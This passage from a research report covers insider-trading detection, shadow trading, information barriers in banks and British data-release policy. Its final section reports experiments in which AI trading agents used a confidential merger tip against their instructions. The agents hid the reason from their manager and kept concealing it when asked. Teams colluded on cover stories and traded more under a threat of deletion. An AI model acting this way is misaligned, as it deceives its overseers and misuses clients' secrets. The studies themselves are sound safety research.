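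The CAT shows what someone ordered and when, but not what they had read, whom they had spoken to, or why they placed the order. It also no longer identifies investors directly. In January 2026 the SEC approved an amendment that removed names, addresses, birth years and taxpayer numbers from the reports and ordered the deletion of customer data already collected. Investigators can still link orders from the same pseudonymous customer, but they need another source to learn who the customer is.

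Civil-liberties lawyers argue that even this version is an unconstitutional search of people who have done nothing suspicious. The more immediate dispute is over money. The projected annual cost had passed $248 million before savings cut the 2025 forecast to about $196 million, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC moves to cut costs for Consolidated Audit Trail after court setback*. In July 2025 the Eleventh Circuit struck down the SEC's 2023 plan for sharing these costs but left the system in place, according to Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025).

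The SEC then approved a two-year substitute that divides the cost of each trade equally between the exchange or other self-regulatory body, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker, according to *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*. In February 2026 the SEC told the trading firm Citadel Securities that it would not immediately stop the CAT's operators from spending money they had collected under the old plan, according to Corso's (2026) *SEC Rejects Call To Halt Consolidated Audit Trail Spending*. By May, Citadel Securities and the American Securities Association had returned to the Eleventh Circuit to challenge an SEC order and ask for a stay. SIFMA, a larger industry group, supported them in its *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2026).

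On November 20, 2026, the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 613, which created the CAT, according to Newsroom America's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Rule 613 to Restructure Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026). The database would survive, but the SEC would take it over from the 29 exchanges and associations that now run it, and Congress would pay for it, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Exchanges and brokers would keep reporting substantially the same data. The public can comment until January 25, 2027. The CAT is still producing cases such as Balli's, but who will own and fund it in the long term is undecided.

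### How insiders respond to legal risk

Insiders respond to the risk of punishment. In *Legal Risk and Insider Trading* (2024), Marcin Kacperczyk and Emiliano Pagnotta used hand-collected data from 530 SEC investigations to study two events that changed the penalties insiders could expect. When the risk was higher, insiders traded earlier and less aggressively, and concentrated on more valuable tips.

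The explanation is that a large order earns more if the insider isn't caught, but it also pushes up the price, attracts attention and increases the likely penalty. As the risk rises, the insider does better with smaller orders, and marginal tips are no longer worth using. The paper presents this as evidence that deterrence works, which seems right. But all 530 investigations concern people who came to the SEC's attention, so the data omit anyone who adapted well enough to avoid suspicion.

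Some insiders change their methods after one other person is charged. The SEC (2014) charged Dimitry Braverman, who worked in the IT department of the law firm Wilson Sonsini, with making more than $300,000 by trading before clients' mergers. At first he used accounts in his own name. After the authorities charged a lawyer who had worked at the same firm, he switched to an account in a relative's name. A control limited to employees' own accounts would have caught only the trades he made before the switch.

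These responses make measures based on unusual volume harder to interpret. If a crackdown persuades insiders to place smaller orders, abnormal trading before mergers will fall even if just as many people are breaking the law. The crackdown still reduces harm, because smaller orders do less damage, but detecting them will require a lower alert threshold, which will produce more false alarms.

### Shadow trading

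An insider can also trade in a similar company instead of the one investigators will be watching. In August 2016 Matthew Panuwat, an executive at the drug company Medivation, received an email from its chief executive indicating that Pfizer was likely to buy the company soon. Wilson and colleagues recount that seven minutes later he bought call options on Incyte, another cancer-drug company. When the takeover became public, Incyte's shares rose 7.7% and he made about $107,000.

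The two companies had no direct business relationship, and neither mentioned the other in its annual report. The SEC argued that they were still "economically linked", because few mid-sized cancer-drug companies remained for large ones to buy, so a bid for one raised the value of the others. The case is reputed to be the first of its kind (Golemac, Nguyen and Li, 2025, *Shadow trading*). A jury found Panuwat liable in April 2024, and the judge set a penalty of $321,197, three times his profit.

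Patterson Belknap's *Shadow Trading Conviction Draws Maximum Penalty* reports that the judge also rejected the argument that the SEC had to show Panuwat knew his employer prohibited the Incyte trades, and accepted that timing and silence can be evidence of intent. Panuwat appealed. The appeals judges appeared divided at the hearing in June 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC’s ‘Shadow Trading’ Case May Hinge on Company Policy Language* (2026). They had not ruled by August.

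Shadow trading makes the traditional search much harder. An insider may have bought shares in any company whose price would respond to the news, so a regulator can't just look for unusual volume in the target's shares. Wilson and colleagues tested whether public documents could narrow the search. They chose 30 takeovers from 2013 to 2023 in five industries. For each one, they gave Google's language model Gemini 3.1 Pro the management's discussion from the target's annual report and used it to list ten similar companies. They then used the model to score each company's similarity to the target from 0 to 1, based on the same section of that company's report.

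The researchers compared the scores with what happened to each company's shares on the day of the announcement. For company $i$ they calculated an abnormal return,

$$AR_i = R_i - R_{\text{sector}},$$

where $R_i$ is the change in its share price that day and $R_{\text{sector}}$ is the change in a fund that tracks its industry. If similarity in the filings identifies the companies that a takeover will affect, those with higher scores should have higher abnormal returns.

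Similarity and abnormal return were almost unrelated. Across 217 observations, their rank correlation was 0.07, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Within individual takeovers, the correlation averaged 0.05, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.18. For Medivation, the model ranked Incyte third, and Incyte beat its sector by about 5%. But the press has covered the Panuwat case widely since 2021, so the model's training data may have included the answer.

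The study is good evidence that a compliance officer could not draw up a reliable list of forbidden shares by ranking companies' filings. It is much weaker evidence against economic linkage. The model had already picked every company in the test for its similarity to the target, so the study compares similar companies only with one another. The study also subtracts the sector's return, which removes any gain shared by the whole industry, even though a shadow trader could profit from that gain too. And insiders see more than public filings. The evidence in Panuwat's case included an investment bankers' chart that placed Medivation and Incyte in the same small group of cancer-drug companies.

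Wilson and colleagues conclude that enforcement against shadow trading requires a search of the whole market. Investigators may be able to avoid that by starting with the people who knew about a deal and examining everything they bought. A company could do this more easily with its own AI agents, because it can record which agents opened a file and what orders they placed afterwards. It would still have to decide which of those orders were related to the secret. About one public company in five now bans shadow trading in its insider-trading policy, but a ban that refers only to "economically linked" companies leaves someone to decide later which companies are linked.

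### Front-running and the innocent explanation

Front-running cases depend on accurate clocks, because a broker has to have acted before the client's trade. The SEC's November 2026 proposal would require most firms to keep the clocks that record trading within 50 milliseconds of federal standard time. Two compliant clocks could still differ by 100 milliseconds, so a broker's order that appears to precede a client's by 60 milliseconds may have come second.

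Even a perfect sequence would not show what the broker knew, and it shows even less when the broker passes the news to another client instead of trading. Andrea Barbon, Marco Di Maggio, Francesco Franzoni and Augustin Landier found signs of such leaks in *Brokers and Order Flow Leakage* (2019). They used records of individual trades to study funds whose forced, rapid sales of large holdings temporarily pushed prices down, and to identify the brokers who handled those sales.

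Other clients of those brokers were more likely to sell alongside the struggling fund than to buy from it. Selling early and buying back after the price had fallen earned them about 0.25% over ten days and raised the fund's cost of selling by 40%. The fund would have had trouble telling this harm apart from bad luck in a falling market.

The pattern across many sales suggests that brokers were leaking information, but it would be hard to use as evidence against any particular client. Suppose a fund begins to sell a large holding at ten o'clock, and another client of the same broker sells the same shares at eleven. The broker may have called the second client about the sale. Or the client may have noticed the falling price, followed a rule to sell falling shares, or read the same poor results that led the fund to sell. Without a recorded call or a message, a prosecutor has little evidence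 to rebut the other explanations, and thousands of similar trades by other people will have been innocent.

### Leaks from government, and bets on secrets

Governments prosecute very few of the officials who leak to the press. In *The Leaky Leviathan* (2013), law professor David Pozen counted roughly a dozen criminal cases in all of US history, although leaks of classified information appear in the news constantly. Prosecutors have brought more cases since, but still far fewer than there are leaks.

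One reason is that leakers are hard to identify, since many officials may have seen a document and journalists protect their sources. But Pozen's main argument is that the government tolerates leaks because it benefits from them. Senior officials leak to explain or promote their own policies. Because genuine leaks are common, readers are also more likely to believe stories the White House plants, which would be easy to recognize if enforcement were strict. If Pozen is right, better surveillance alone would not lead to many more prosecutions. A company could similarly be tempted to tolerate an AI agent's misuse of clients' secrets if the misuse was making it money.

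Prediction markets have given people another way to profit from secrets. Customers trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, such as an election result or a military strike. An official who knows what is about to happen can bet on it without telling anyone, so there may be no message for investigators to find and no journalist involved.

The cases so far have come to light in different ways. In February 2026 the US exchange Kalshi announced that it had penalized an editor who worked for the YouTube star MrBeast, after its surveillance system flagged his nearly perfect record on long-odds bets. It also penalized a candidate for governor of California who had bet on his own campaign and posted a video about it. In January 2026 a new account on another site, Polymarket, won more than $400,000 by betting that Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, would lose power. It had placed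 the bets shortly before American forces captured him. Polymarket records its trades on a public blockchain, so outsiders quickly noticed the account, but the blockchain does not show who owns it.

US authorities have since brought an insider-trading case against Michele Spagnuolo, a Google employee. According to Law360's *Prediction Market Case Will Test US Insider Trading Reach*, lawyers at Akin think the case may clarify how far the Commodity Exchange Act, the federal law on futures and similar contracts, applies to trading abroad. Many prediction-market contracts attract few traders, so an insider's large, correct bet on an unlikely event is easier to notice there than among the day's trades in a big company's shares.

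### What happened when Britain ended early access

A change in British policy lets us compare policing the use of secrets with giving them to fewer people. Until 2017, ministers, advisers and other officials could see important economic statistics 24 hours before publication, so that ministers would be ready to comment. The number of people with early access to the figures on gross domestic product (GDP) rose from 10 or 11 in 2006–2009 to around 50 in 2015–2017, and more than 100 people could see some of the other data. An official review in 2016 mentioned breaches of the rules. On July 1, 2017, the Office for National Statistics ended the practice, with narrow exceptions, and the Bank of England followed later that month.

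Kurov, Sancetta and Wolfe (2022), in *Drift Begone! Release Policies and Preannouncement Informed Trading*, studied the pound's exchange rate against the dollar before and after the change, using futures prices from 2012 to 2019. They first measured how surprising each figure was, by subtracting the median forecast of professional economists from the published number. They then checked whether the pound had begun to move in the right direction before publication. Their measure of early trading was

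$$\text{drift share} = \frac{\text{price move from 90 minutes to 5 seconds before release}}{\text{price move from 90 minutes before to 5 minutes after release}}.$$

Without a leak or unusually good forecasting, the share of the price move that comes before a release should be close to zero. Before July 2017 it was 50% for consumer prices and 30% for industrial production, and averaged 42% across those two and retail sales. For a typical surprise in retail sales, the pound moved about 0.22% in total, of which about 0.10% came before the release. Most of that early move came in the last 30 minutes. That timing would suit an informed trader, because waiting reduces the risk that unrelated news will move the price, and heavy trading by others makes the trader's own orders easier to hide.

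After early access ended, the drift fell by about 94%, to a level too small to distinguish from zero. A fall of that size would have cut the early move for retail sales from 0.10% to less than 0.01%. The reaction at release grew by about a third, and prices took a few seconds longer to adjust, as one would expect if the news was now reaching everyone at once.

So trading ahead of the releases stopped, as far as the price data can show. The paper does not prove that officials had been leaking, because it contains no evidence about who traded. Some investors forecast official figures very well from satellite images and other private data, but they would have had no reason to stop in July 2017. The paper also covers two business surveys that private companies publish and that officials had never received early. The pound moved when these surveys were released but did not drift beforehand. The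 2016 Brexit referendum does not explain the change either, since it had no significant effect on the drift.

The study covers only about 30 releases of each statistic after the change, so a small amount of leaking could have continued unnoticed. There had been no significant drift before GDP releases even while officials received the figures early, so access alone does not always lead to detectable trading. Traders with leaked figures might also have moved to other markets, though they would have had a reason to prefer the currency market. It is unregulated, which is partly why the researchers chose it, while the Financial Conduct Authority would pursue insider trading in shares or government bond futures.

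Even so, a fall of 94% is far larger than any that studies of prosecution or whistleblowing have found. Britain achieved it without identifying leakers, proving intent or examining trades. It also avoided adaptation, because people who have never seen the figures cannot use them more cautiously or trade a related asset instead.

Britain could restrict access this way because most of the people on the lists did not need the figures a day early. It kept exceptions for those who did, including a few people at the Bank of England when inflation or employment figures were due just before an interest-rate decision. It also continued to let selected journalists read some statistics in locked briefing rooms, where they could prepare reports but not send anything out. This compromise between full access and none requires constant checking. At a similar room in the US Department of Labor, one person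 used a phone that should have been in a container by the door, and news organizations had installed equipment that officials could not inspect.

A banker drafting a merger contract needs to know the price before it is announced. A firm has to give such people access to the information and then try to keep it from colleagues who trade.

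## Do information barriers inside banks work?

Banks that lend, advise and trade use information barriers, also called ethical walls or Chinese walls, to separate employees who receive secrets, such as loan officers and merger advisers, from those who buy and sell securities. Two recent studies of trading records give mixed evidence on how well these barriers work. One found that German banks traded profitably before unexpected news about companies they lent to. The other found no sign that currency dealers and investment funds in the same banking group shared information.

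### What a barrier consists of

*China Walls* (Lee, Nathan and Wang, 2024) lists the usual parts of an information barrier. The separated groups work in different offices with their own entrances and lifts, behind opaque, soundproof partitions if they share a floor. An employee who changes sides has to wait out a cooling-off period. The bank keeps a list of securities that employees may not trade or advise on. It stores all business emails and messages, and reviews those that contain confidential information. It also appoints officers to enforce the barrier and plans how to respond to leaks.

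Some executives oversee both sides of the barrier. The bank is supposed to record each time one of them receives a secret, and that executive must then stay out of any business the secret affects.

### Why regulators punish weak barriers

Barriers began as a legal defence. Suppose a dealer receives a large order from a hedge fund, and a mutual fund in the dealer's corporate group could profit from knowing about it. American court rulings in the 1960s gave such a group incompatible duties. It had to use what it knew for the mutual fund's investors, keep the hedge fund's order secret, and avoid trading against the public on secret information. According to Lee and colleagues, in 1968 the SEC began protecting groups from liability if their barriers were strict enough, on the theory that the two sides then counted as separate firms.

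An information barrier can be a powerful defence in court. In a 2007 Australian case, Citigroup's trading arm had bought a million shares in a company the day before a takeover bid for it was announced, while Citigroup's investment bankers were advising the bidder. The judge accepted that the barrier between the traders and the bankers was sufficient and dismissed the case.

European Union law similarly lets a bank trade a borrower's shares while its loan officers hold inside information about that borrower, provided that the bank has effective arrangements to keep the information from its traders. Because this barrier replaces a ban on trading, regulators have good reason to inspect it.

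According to Lee and colleagues, American regulators used to act mostly after they had found a fraud. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 let them act against conduct that merely raises the risk of misuse. In 2018 Mizuho Securities paid $1.25 million, partly for failing to maintain barriers between its trading desks. In 2021 J.P. Morgan was fined $125 million for failing to keep work messages that employees had sent on their own devices. (Lee and colleagues name Morgan Stanley, but the SEC order they cite is against J.P. Morgan.) By early 2024, fines for similar failures had passed $2 billion. The SEC also charged the trading firm Virtu Financial over a database that employees on both sides of its information barrier could open, without producing evidence that anything had leaked.

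This approach avoids having to prove what a trader knew, since an investigator can easily show that a database was open to the wrong people. But a bank could keep every message and restrict access to its records while its traders still learned secrets some other way. Researchers have to look at the trades to find out whether that happens.

### How German banks traded their borrowers' shares

German banks may lend to a company and also trade its shares for their own profit (proprietary trading). The United States has largely banned proprietary trading by banks with insured deposits. A company's main lender learns a lot about it because loan contracts usually require borrowers to report important changes in their business.

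*Know Your Customer* (Haselmann, Leuz and Schreiber 2023, revised July 2026) combines two sets of confidential records from 2012 to 2017, the central bank's register of who had lent to whom and the financial regulator BaFin's record of every trade. The two agencies had never linked these records for supervision. The paper examines 168 million trades, worth €3.5 trillion, that 47 banks made around the time of 39,994 corporate events at 618 listed companies. It calls a bank a company's "relationship bank" if it was the company's largest lender or had made at least 25% of its loans.

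For each bank and event, they measured trading over the two weeks beforehand:

$$\text{net purchases} = \frac{\text{shares bought} - \text{shares sold}}{\text{shares outstanding}} \times 10{,}000.$$

The researchers compared trading by relationship banks with trading by other banks before the same event. They also compared each bank's trading in its borrowers' shares with its trading in the shares of other companies in the same industry.

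Unscheduled events, such as profit warnings and special dividends, are the most revealing. Relationship banks bought about 0.13 units more than other banks before good news and sold about 0.07 more before bad news. Haselmann and colleagues describe the combined gap of 0.20 as extra buying before good news, but their equation splits it between that buying and the extra selling before bad news. For a company worth €2.2 billion, the average in the sample, 0.13 units is only about €29,000 of shares. This average includes the many events before which a bank did not trade.

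The gap grew to 0.31 for news that moved the share price by more than 2%, but was not statistically significant for news that moved it less. The banks built these positions in the two weeks before the event and reversed them over the following month.

The direction of trades is easier to interpret. A bank that traded at random would be on the right side before an event half the time and reverse its position afterwards half the time, so it would do both 25% of the time. Around large unscheduled news, banks with no lending relationship did both 25.8% of the time. A lending relationship raised this by 6.2 percentage points, to about 32%. So even banks with a lending relationship usually didn't do both, either because they seldom had useful information or because their barriers stopped most of it.

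Among the 33 banks with suitable data from 2014 to 2017, each lending relationship still brought in about €400,000 of extra trading profit a quarter, though this estimate is very uncertain (95% interval roughly €75,000 to €725,000). A relationship bank had 11 such borrowers on average, which implies about €4.4 million a quarter. The banks lost money on average on shares of companies to which they were not the main lender.

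### Could expertise explain it?

The banks did better before surprises than before scheduled events such as annual results, which suggests that industry expertise doesn't fully explain their success. A bank that lends to chemical companies may employ people who understand the industry, and their advice could help its traders without anyone revealing a secret. But such expertise should help most with scheduled events, because analysts prepare for them. Haselmann and colleagues ran three further tests.

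The first test used the beginning and end of lending relationships. Expertise takes time to build and should not disappear when a loan is repaid. Within the same pair of bank and company, the gap between buying before good news and buying before bad news was 0.27 during the relationship and close to zero outside it. The period after a relationship ended is the most interesting part of the test, but its estimate is the least certain. It is 0.03, with a 95% interval that reaches about 0.28, so the banks might have kept their whole advantage. The estimate for all periods outside a relationship is more precise, with an upper limit of about 0.17.

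The second test used new loans, because a bank asks for fresh information before it lends. The gap, again within the same pairs, was 0.85 in the quarter after a large new loan and 0.24 at other times.

The third test is the most persuasive. Suppose a bank lends to company A but not to company B, and A is about to announce a merger with B. The bank could learn of the merger from A. Around such joint announcements, banks in this position were about 20 percentage points more likely to trade B's shares in the right direction, both before and after the news. They had no advantage around B's other announcements, where any expertise about B should also have helped. The 20-point figure is rough because the test has only 742 observations, but it's hard to think of an innocent explanation for the contrast.

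The researchers conclude that they have "all but" ruled out expertise as an explanation, which seems fair for the tests taken together. But they could not observe anyone passing on a secret, and the results do not show that any particular trader broke the law.

### The people above the wall

A 2012 SEC staff review of American brokers found that employees with confidential information often talked informally to those responsible for sales and trading, and kept no record of it. At some firms, senior executives above the wall received confidential information without any monitoring or restriction. This summary of the review comes from conference slides by Haselmann, Leuz and Schreiber (2025), also titled *Know Your Customer*.

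Banks could fix those failures with better discipline. A bigger difficulty is that banking rules require some people to see both the lending and the trading side. A bank might lend a company €100 million and also own a large block of its shares, and both would lose value if the company failed. To prevent banks from overlooking such combined risks, the international Basel III standards and German rules require them to manage risk centrally across the whole institution. Risk managers must not pass on what they learn from the lending side, but they also set traders' limits.

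Suppose a bank's trading desk has sold short 60,000 shares in a company that borrows from the bank, so the desk will lose money if the price rises. The loan department learns that the company is about to receive a takeover bid. A risk manager therefore cuts the desk's limit to zero, and the trader buys back the 60,000 shares before the announcement. Nobody told the trader about the bid, but the purchase depended on it. In the notation for noninterference used earlier, the trader's decision is $D(x, L(s))$, where $L(s)$ is a limit that depends on the secret $s$. A change in $s$ that changes the limit can also change the trade.

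The bank can close this channel by setting limits without using the secret, but then its risk managers cannot respond to the danger they were hired to watch for. A list of barred securities can also leak information, because a trader who sees a new name on it can guess that something is about to happen. A program that supervised several AI agents and adjusted their permissions would create the same kind of channel.

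Haselmann and colleagues looked at the positions banks already held for signs that risk managers pass information to traders. Before good news, relationship banks that had bet against the borrower bought 0.81 units more than other banks, while those with no position bought 0.04 units more. Before bad news, relationship banks that owned the shares sold 0.25 units more. This is roughly what we would expect if risk managers were telling traders to close dangerous positions.

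A trader tipped off by a loan officer might also do this, since someone about to lose money has the most reason to act. Relationship banks that already owned the shares also bought 0.16 units more before good news, which a lower limit cannot explain. The authors accept that these results are not proof. In another test, reported in their 2025 slides but not in the July 2026 paper, the effect was concentrated among borrowers about whom risk managers had the most information. Risk management is therefore a plausible channel, but probably not the only one.

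### Were the banks hiding their trades?

Banks tended to build their well-timed positions in the shares of companies they lent to through many small trades, even after the researchers allowed for the size of the position. The same bank also changed how it traded a company's shares when a lending relationship with that company began or ended. If information reached traders only by accident, they would have no reason to trade borrowers' shares differently from others.

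The banks also had no detectable advantage before news that moved the price by more than 10%. Nearly all the insider-trading prosecutions that BaFin described in its annual reports from 2012 to 2017 involved moves of that size. The banks may have been avoiding the events that BaFin was most likely to investigate. James Barth, a finance professor at Auburn University, suggested to the online magazine ProMarket that supervisors may worry less about modest profits, which would make avoiding those events a sensible strategy.

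Neither pattern proves concealment. Informed traders split orders whether or not they fear a regulator, because splitting keeps the price from moving against them. The sample of very large news events is also fairly small.

Other traders seem to have been suspicious of relationship banks. Traders know who they are dealing with when they trade directly, but not when they trade on an exchange. When relationship banks traded their borrowers' shares directly, they paid about one cent a share more when they bought and received about one cent less when they sold, which was 22–23% of the usual gap between buying and selling prices. Before large good news, the banks did more of their buying on exchanges.

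### Currency dealers and funds

Lee and colleagues studied a different barrier, between dealers and investment funds in the same banking group. A currency dealer sees its clients' orders and could warn a sister fund about a big one. They obtained records of about 20 million trades in the Israeli shekel from January 2019 to March 2024, covering 46 dealers and 7,775 funds. Israeli regulators do not enforce these barriers, but every banking group in the sample is active in the United States and has to satisfy the SEC.

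The researchers assumed that an exceptionally large trade is a sign of valuable private information. They took the largest 0.1% of each firm's trades and checked whether other firms traded more than usual around the same day. If $V$ is a firm's daily trading volume, measured in standard deviations of its own normal volume, the effect for firms in the same group is

$$\left(V^{\text{event}}_{\text{same group}} - V^{\text{before}}_{\text{same group}}\right) - \left(V^{\text{event}}_{\text{unrelated}} - V^{\text{before}}_{\text{unrelated}}\right).$$

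Public news makes everyone trade more, so subtracting the change in trading at unrelated firms removes its effect. If firms in the same group had just subscribed to the same research, some of them should have started trading more before the large trade, but the researchers found no such rise.

The researchers also needed to show that the test can detect sharing where it exists. Earlier research had found that dealers and their regular clients share information, as in the stockbrokers' leaks described above, so they ran the same test on unaffiliated dealers and funds that often traded with each other. They left out any pair that traded with each other on the day of the large trade or in the five trading days after it. They also tested funds that belonged to the same group and had no barrier between them.

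| Who made the large trade, and who might have learned of it | Barrier? | Extra trading that day (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Dealer, then a fund in the same group | Yes | None detected; could be up to 0.53 |
| Dealer, then an unaffiliated fund that is a regular client | No | 0.76 |
| Fund, then a dealer in the same group | Yes | None detected; could be up to 0.082 |
| Fund, then an unaffiliated dealer it regularly uses | No | About 0.18 |
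| Fund, then a fund in the same group that uses different dealers | No | 1.80 |

When Lee and colleagues repeated the test with each firm's medium-sized and smallest trades, none of the groups reacted, which supports the assumption that large trades carry information. Lee and colleagues conclude that dealers and funds in the same group do not share important information but would without the barriers, and that regulators are therefore enforcing the barriers effectively.

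### What the shekel test could have missed

Lee and colleagues describe the result for dealers and their sister funds as precisely zero, which is too strong. The test rules out a response above 0.53 standard deviations on the day of the trade, but it could have missed one of 0.50, which would be about two-thirds as strong as the response among regular clients. The test is more sensitive in the other direction, from funds to dealers, where the upper limit is a little under half the response among unaffiliated partners.

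The averages over the whole period from the large trade onward are less reassuring, because they don't rule out sharing inside the banking groups as strong as sharing between regular partners. The average response for sister funds was 0.016, with a 95% interval from about −0.38 to 0.41, which includes the 0.15 for regular clients. For sister dealers, the upper limit is about 0.08, which is above the 0.05 for unaffiliated dealers.

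One set of results points to a breach. Among dealers and funds that specialize in currency swaps, sister funds increased their trading by 1.95 standard deviations after a dealer made a large trade, and sister dealers increased theirs by 0.45 after a fund did. Both increases are statistically significant, although Lee and colleagues say they found no information sharing in any subgroup. They reported 16 subgroup estimates for firms with barriers between them, so one false positive would be unsurprising, but two in the same subgroup are harder to dismiss. These figures come from the paper's December 2024 version, and the March 2025 version no longer includes them. The paper was still unpublished in July 2026, according to co-author Nathan's CV (2026).

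The test also measures only how much firms trade. It would miss a fund that used a tip to cancel a purchase, trade another currency, or change the direction of a trade it already planned to make.

The comparison with sister funds also has a weakness. Two funds in one group may have the same manager, who places orders for both on the same morning. That would produce a very large joint response without anyone passing on a secret, so we could not use it to predict how dealers and funds would behave if the barriers between them were removed.

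### Why do the studies disagree?

Studies of earlier periods also disagree. Most found signs that information crossed the barriers, but a 2012 study by Griffin, Shu and Topaloglu found little evidence of this in trading by investment banks and their clients.

Lee and colleagues suggest that the German data may be too old, since they end in 2017, when regulators were still putting the Dodd-Frank Act into effect. Stricter enforcement could have improved barriers by 2019. But Germany tightened its rules during the study period, requiring banks with very large trading operations to move proprietary trading into separate subsidiaries by July 2016. Haselmann and colleagues found similar signs of informed trading before and after that law, although it had many exemptions and left risk management centralized.

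The strength of enforcement may matter more than the date. The SEC punishes banks for weak barriers even when no information has been misused, while BaFin's published prosecutions were nearly all about large price moves. But enforcement can't be the whole explanation, because some banks faced both regulators. Deutsche Bank is probably in both samples, since the German study includes all the large German universal banks and Lee and colleagues name a Deutsche Bank subsidiary as an example from their sample.

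The German banks also had more to gain from a leak, and more time to use it, than the financial groups Lee and colleagues studied. The large unscheduled announcements in the German study moved share prices by 6.5% on average, and a lender might know about an announcement weeks ahead. Lee and colleagues expect private information about a currency to lose its value within a few trading days. A German trading desk also earned profits directly for the bank, whereas most of a fund's trading gains go to its investors and the group benefits mainly through fees.

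Risk managers above the wall may also explain why the barrier between lending and the bank's own trading leaked, while the one between dealers and funds apparently did not. A bank's loans and its own trading put the same capital at risk, so risk managers have to look at both. A fund invests other people's money, so the group's risk managers have much less reason to change its limits because of something a dealer has learned. Neither study tested this difference directly.

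Finally, the tests differ in what they can detect. Haselmann and colleagues knew when the news came out and whether it was good or bad, so they could find a small shift in the direction of trades. Lee and colleagues could only look for a rise in total volume. If shekel funds had used tips as cautiously as the German banks seem to have done, with modest positions and small orders, that rise might well have been too small to detect. Although the shekel study is good evidence against heavy sharing across the barrier, it is weak evidence against occasional, careful use of tips, so the two sets of results are compatible.

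### When barriers appear to hold

Several conditions favored the barrier between shekel dealers and funds. The two sides had almost no reason to deal with each other, and in more than five years they made four trades with each other, worth $5.51 in total. Probably nobody needed to use one side's secrets to set limits for the other. The information soon lost its value. Regulators could also fine the group for a weak barrier without proving a leak.

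The German banks had few of these advantages. Their risk managers had to use information from the lending side when setting limits for traders, and a ban on conversations between loan officers and traders would not have changed that. The secrets also stayed valuable for weeks, and the authorities kept the lending and trading records separate.

Two studies cannot show which condition matters most, because the barriers they examined differed in every condition at once. The hardest condition to remove is probably the need for someone who sees both sides of the barrier, since a bank without such a person would lose track of its own risks. The bank can at least check what passes through that person by recording each change to a trading limit with the confidential information that prompted it and the trades that followed.

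## Do AI agents misuse information given to them for another purpose?

AI agents have misused confidential information in several experiments, sometimes when their instructions clearly forbade it. No one knows how often they do so in real work. The experiments use invented companies and secrets, but they have a big advantage over studies of bankers because the researchers know exactly what each agent had read and can run the same situation hundreds of times.

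### A simulated trader with a tip

In the best-known experiment, published in 2023 as *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users when Put under Pressure*, Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn had OpenAI's GPT-4 play Alpha, an automated trader at a fictional firm that needed better results. A colleague told Alpha about a merger that was not yet public. GPT-4 often bought shares because of the tip and then reported the trade to its manager without mentioning the tip, although the researchers had not told it to lie.

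The researchers varied the model's instructions, the pressure on it and the stated risk of getting caught. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) notes that the probability of an insider trade differed substantially between permissive, profit-seeking instructions and ones that strongly discouraged such trades. GPT-4 is long out of date, and the experiment matters today mainly because other researchers have reused its setting.

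### One agent, or a team of three

In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the same scenario on seven open-weight models, which anyone can download. Public analysis recommended holding the shares, while the tip gave a strong reason to trade. A single agent did everything in half of the runs, and three agents divided the work in the other half: "Maya" gathered information, "Noah" recommended a strategy, and "Elena" made the decision and reported it to the manager.

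Another AI model then judged whether the agents had traded on the tip, whether they hid the reason in the report, and whether they kept hiding it when the manager asked directly if they had known about the merger. A person checked 700 of the runs and agreed with the AI judge every time.

Single agents traded on the tip in 35.4% of 14,000 runs, and teams in 68.2%. Single agents traded and then kept hiding the reason when questioned in 31.0% of runs, and teams in 62.2%. So in about nine in ten of the runs with a trade, the reason was never admitted. At least with these models, asking an agent for its reasons would be a very poor way to detect misuse.

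These averages combine results from four sets of instructions. The "ethical" set required agents to act lawfully and refuse to act on material nonpublic information. The "ruthless" set directed them to pursue their objective even if that required deception. The results for the ethical set are the most relevant, because a company with an information-use rule would write similar instructions. Under that set, single agents traded and kept concealing it in 7% of runs, and teams did so in 37%.

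The gap between single agents and teams was widest when the researchers added a threat that the firm would close and the agent might be deleted if it missed its target. Under that threat, single agents with ethical instructions traded in 10% of runs, while teams with the same instructions traded in 91%. A clear rule therefore prevented most misuse by single agents but almost none by teams under severe pressure.

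Onyame and colleagues found that the agents had worked out cover stories together, and attribute the gap to coordination. The agents' assigned roles are a simpler explanation for some of it. Maya's role included passing on any private information relevant to the trade, and Noah's included weighing the opportunity against the legal risk. By the time Elena had to decide, the tip had become part of a colleague's recommendation. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of having three agents from the effect of giving them these roles. The order in which they spoke seems to matter less. Under the same threat of closure, three agents based on the smallest Llama model traded and kept concealing it in 78% of runs when they held an open discussion and 85% when they worked in sequence, compared with 24% for a single agent.

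### What a warning about detection did

The researchers also varied what the agents were told about the risk of getting caught. Some were told that regulators were watching closely and would probably notice, and others that detection was unlikely and similar trades had gone unpunished. Two other conditions began with the agent refusing to use the tip, either on ethical and legal grounds or for fear of punishment, and then facing the decision again. The last two columns below are calculated from the published rates.

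| Condition | Single agent traded | Team traded | Single agent traded and kept concealing | Team traded and kept concealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High stated risk of detection | 22.1% | 61.5% | 19.1% | 55.7% |
| Low stated risk of detection | 45.4% | 67.5% | 38.4% | 59.3% |
| Firm may close, agent may be deleted | 41.5% | 95.6% | 36.3% | 86.6% |
| Earlier refusal on principle | 33.1% | 59.7% | 30.8% | 57.3% |
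| Earlier refusal from fear | 35.0% | 57.0% | 30.7% | 52.4% |
| All conditions | 35.4% | 68.2% | 31.0% | 62.2% |

Single agents traded about half as often when the stated risk was high. For teams, the difference was only six percentage points. The single agents that did trade were about as likely to hide the reason in their first report under high risk (89%) as under low risk (88%).

Kacperczyk and Pagnotta found that human insiders also respond to legal risk, but partly by trading earlier and in smaller amounts. This experiment recorded only whether an agent made the trade, so it could not detect changes in timing or size. No agent was ever caught, so the results measure the effect of a sentence about enforcement. A company could write that sentence even if it monitored nothing.

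The two refusal conditions give reason to doubt that an agent will keep its commitments. Single agents traded on the tip in a third of runs even after writing that it must not be used, and the rate was similar whether they had cited ethics or fear.

The tip was present in every condition, so the study does not measure how often the same models would have traded without it. They would probably have traded rarely, given the public recommendation to hold, but 35.4% is not quite the share of trades that the tip caused.

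### How much honesty training helped

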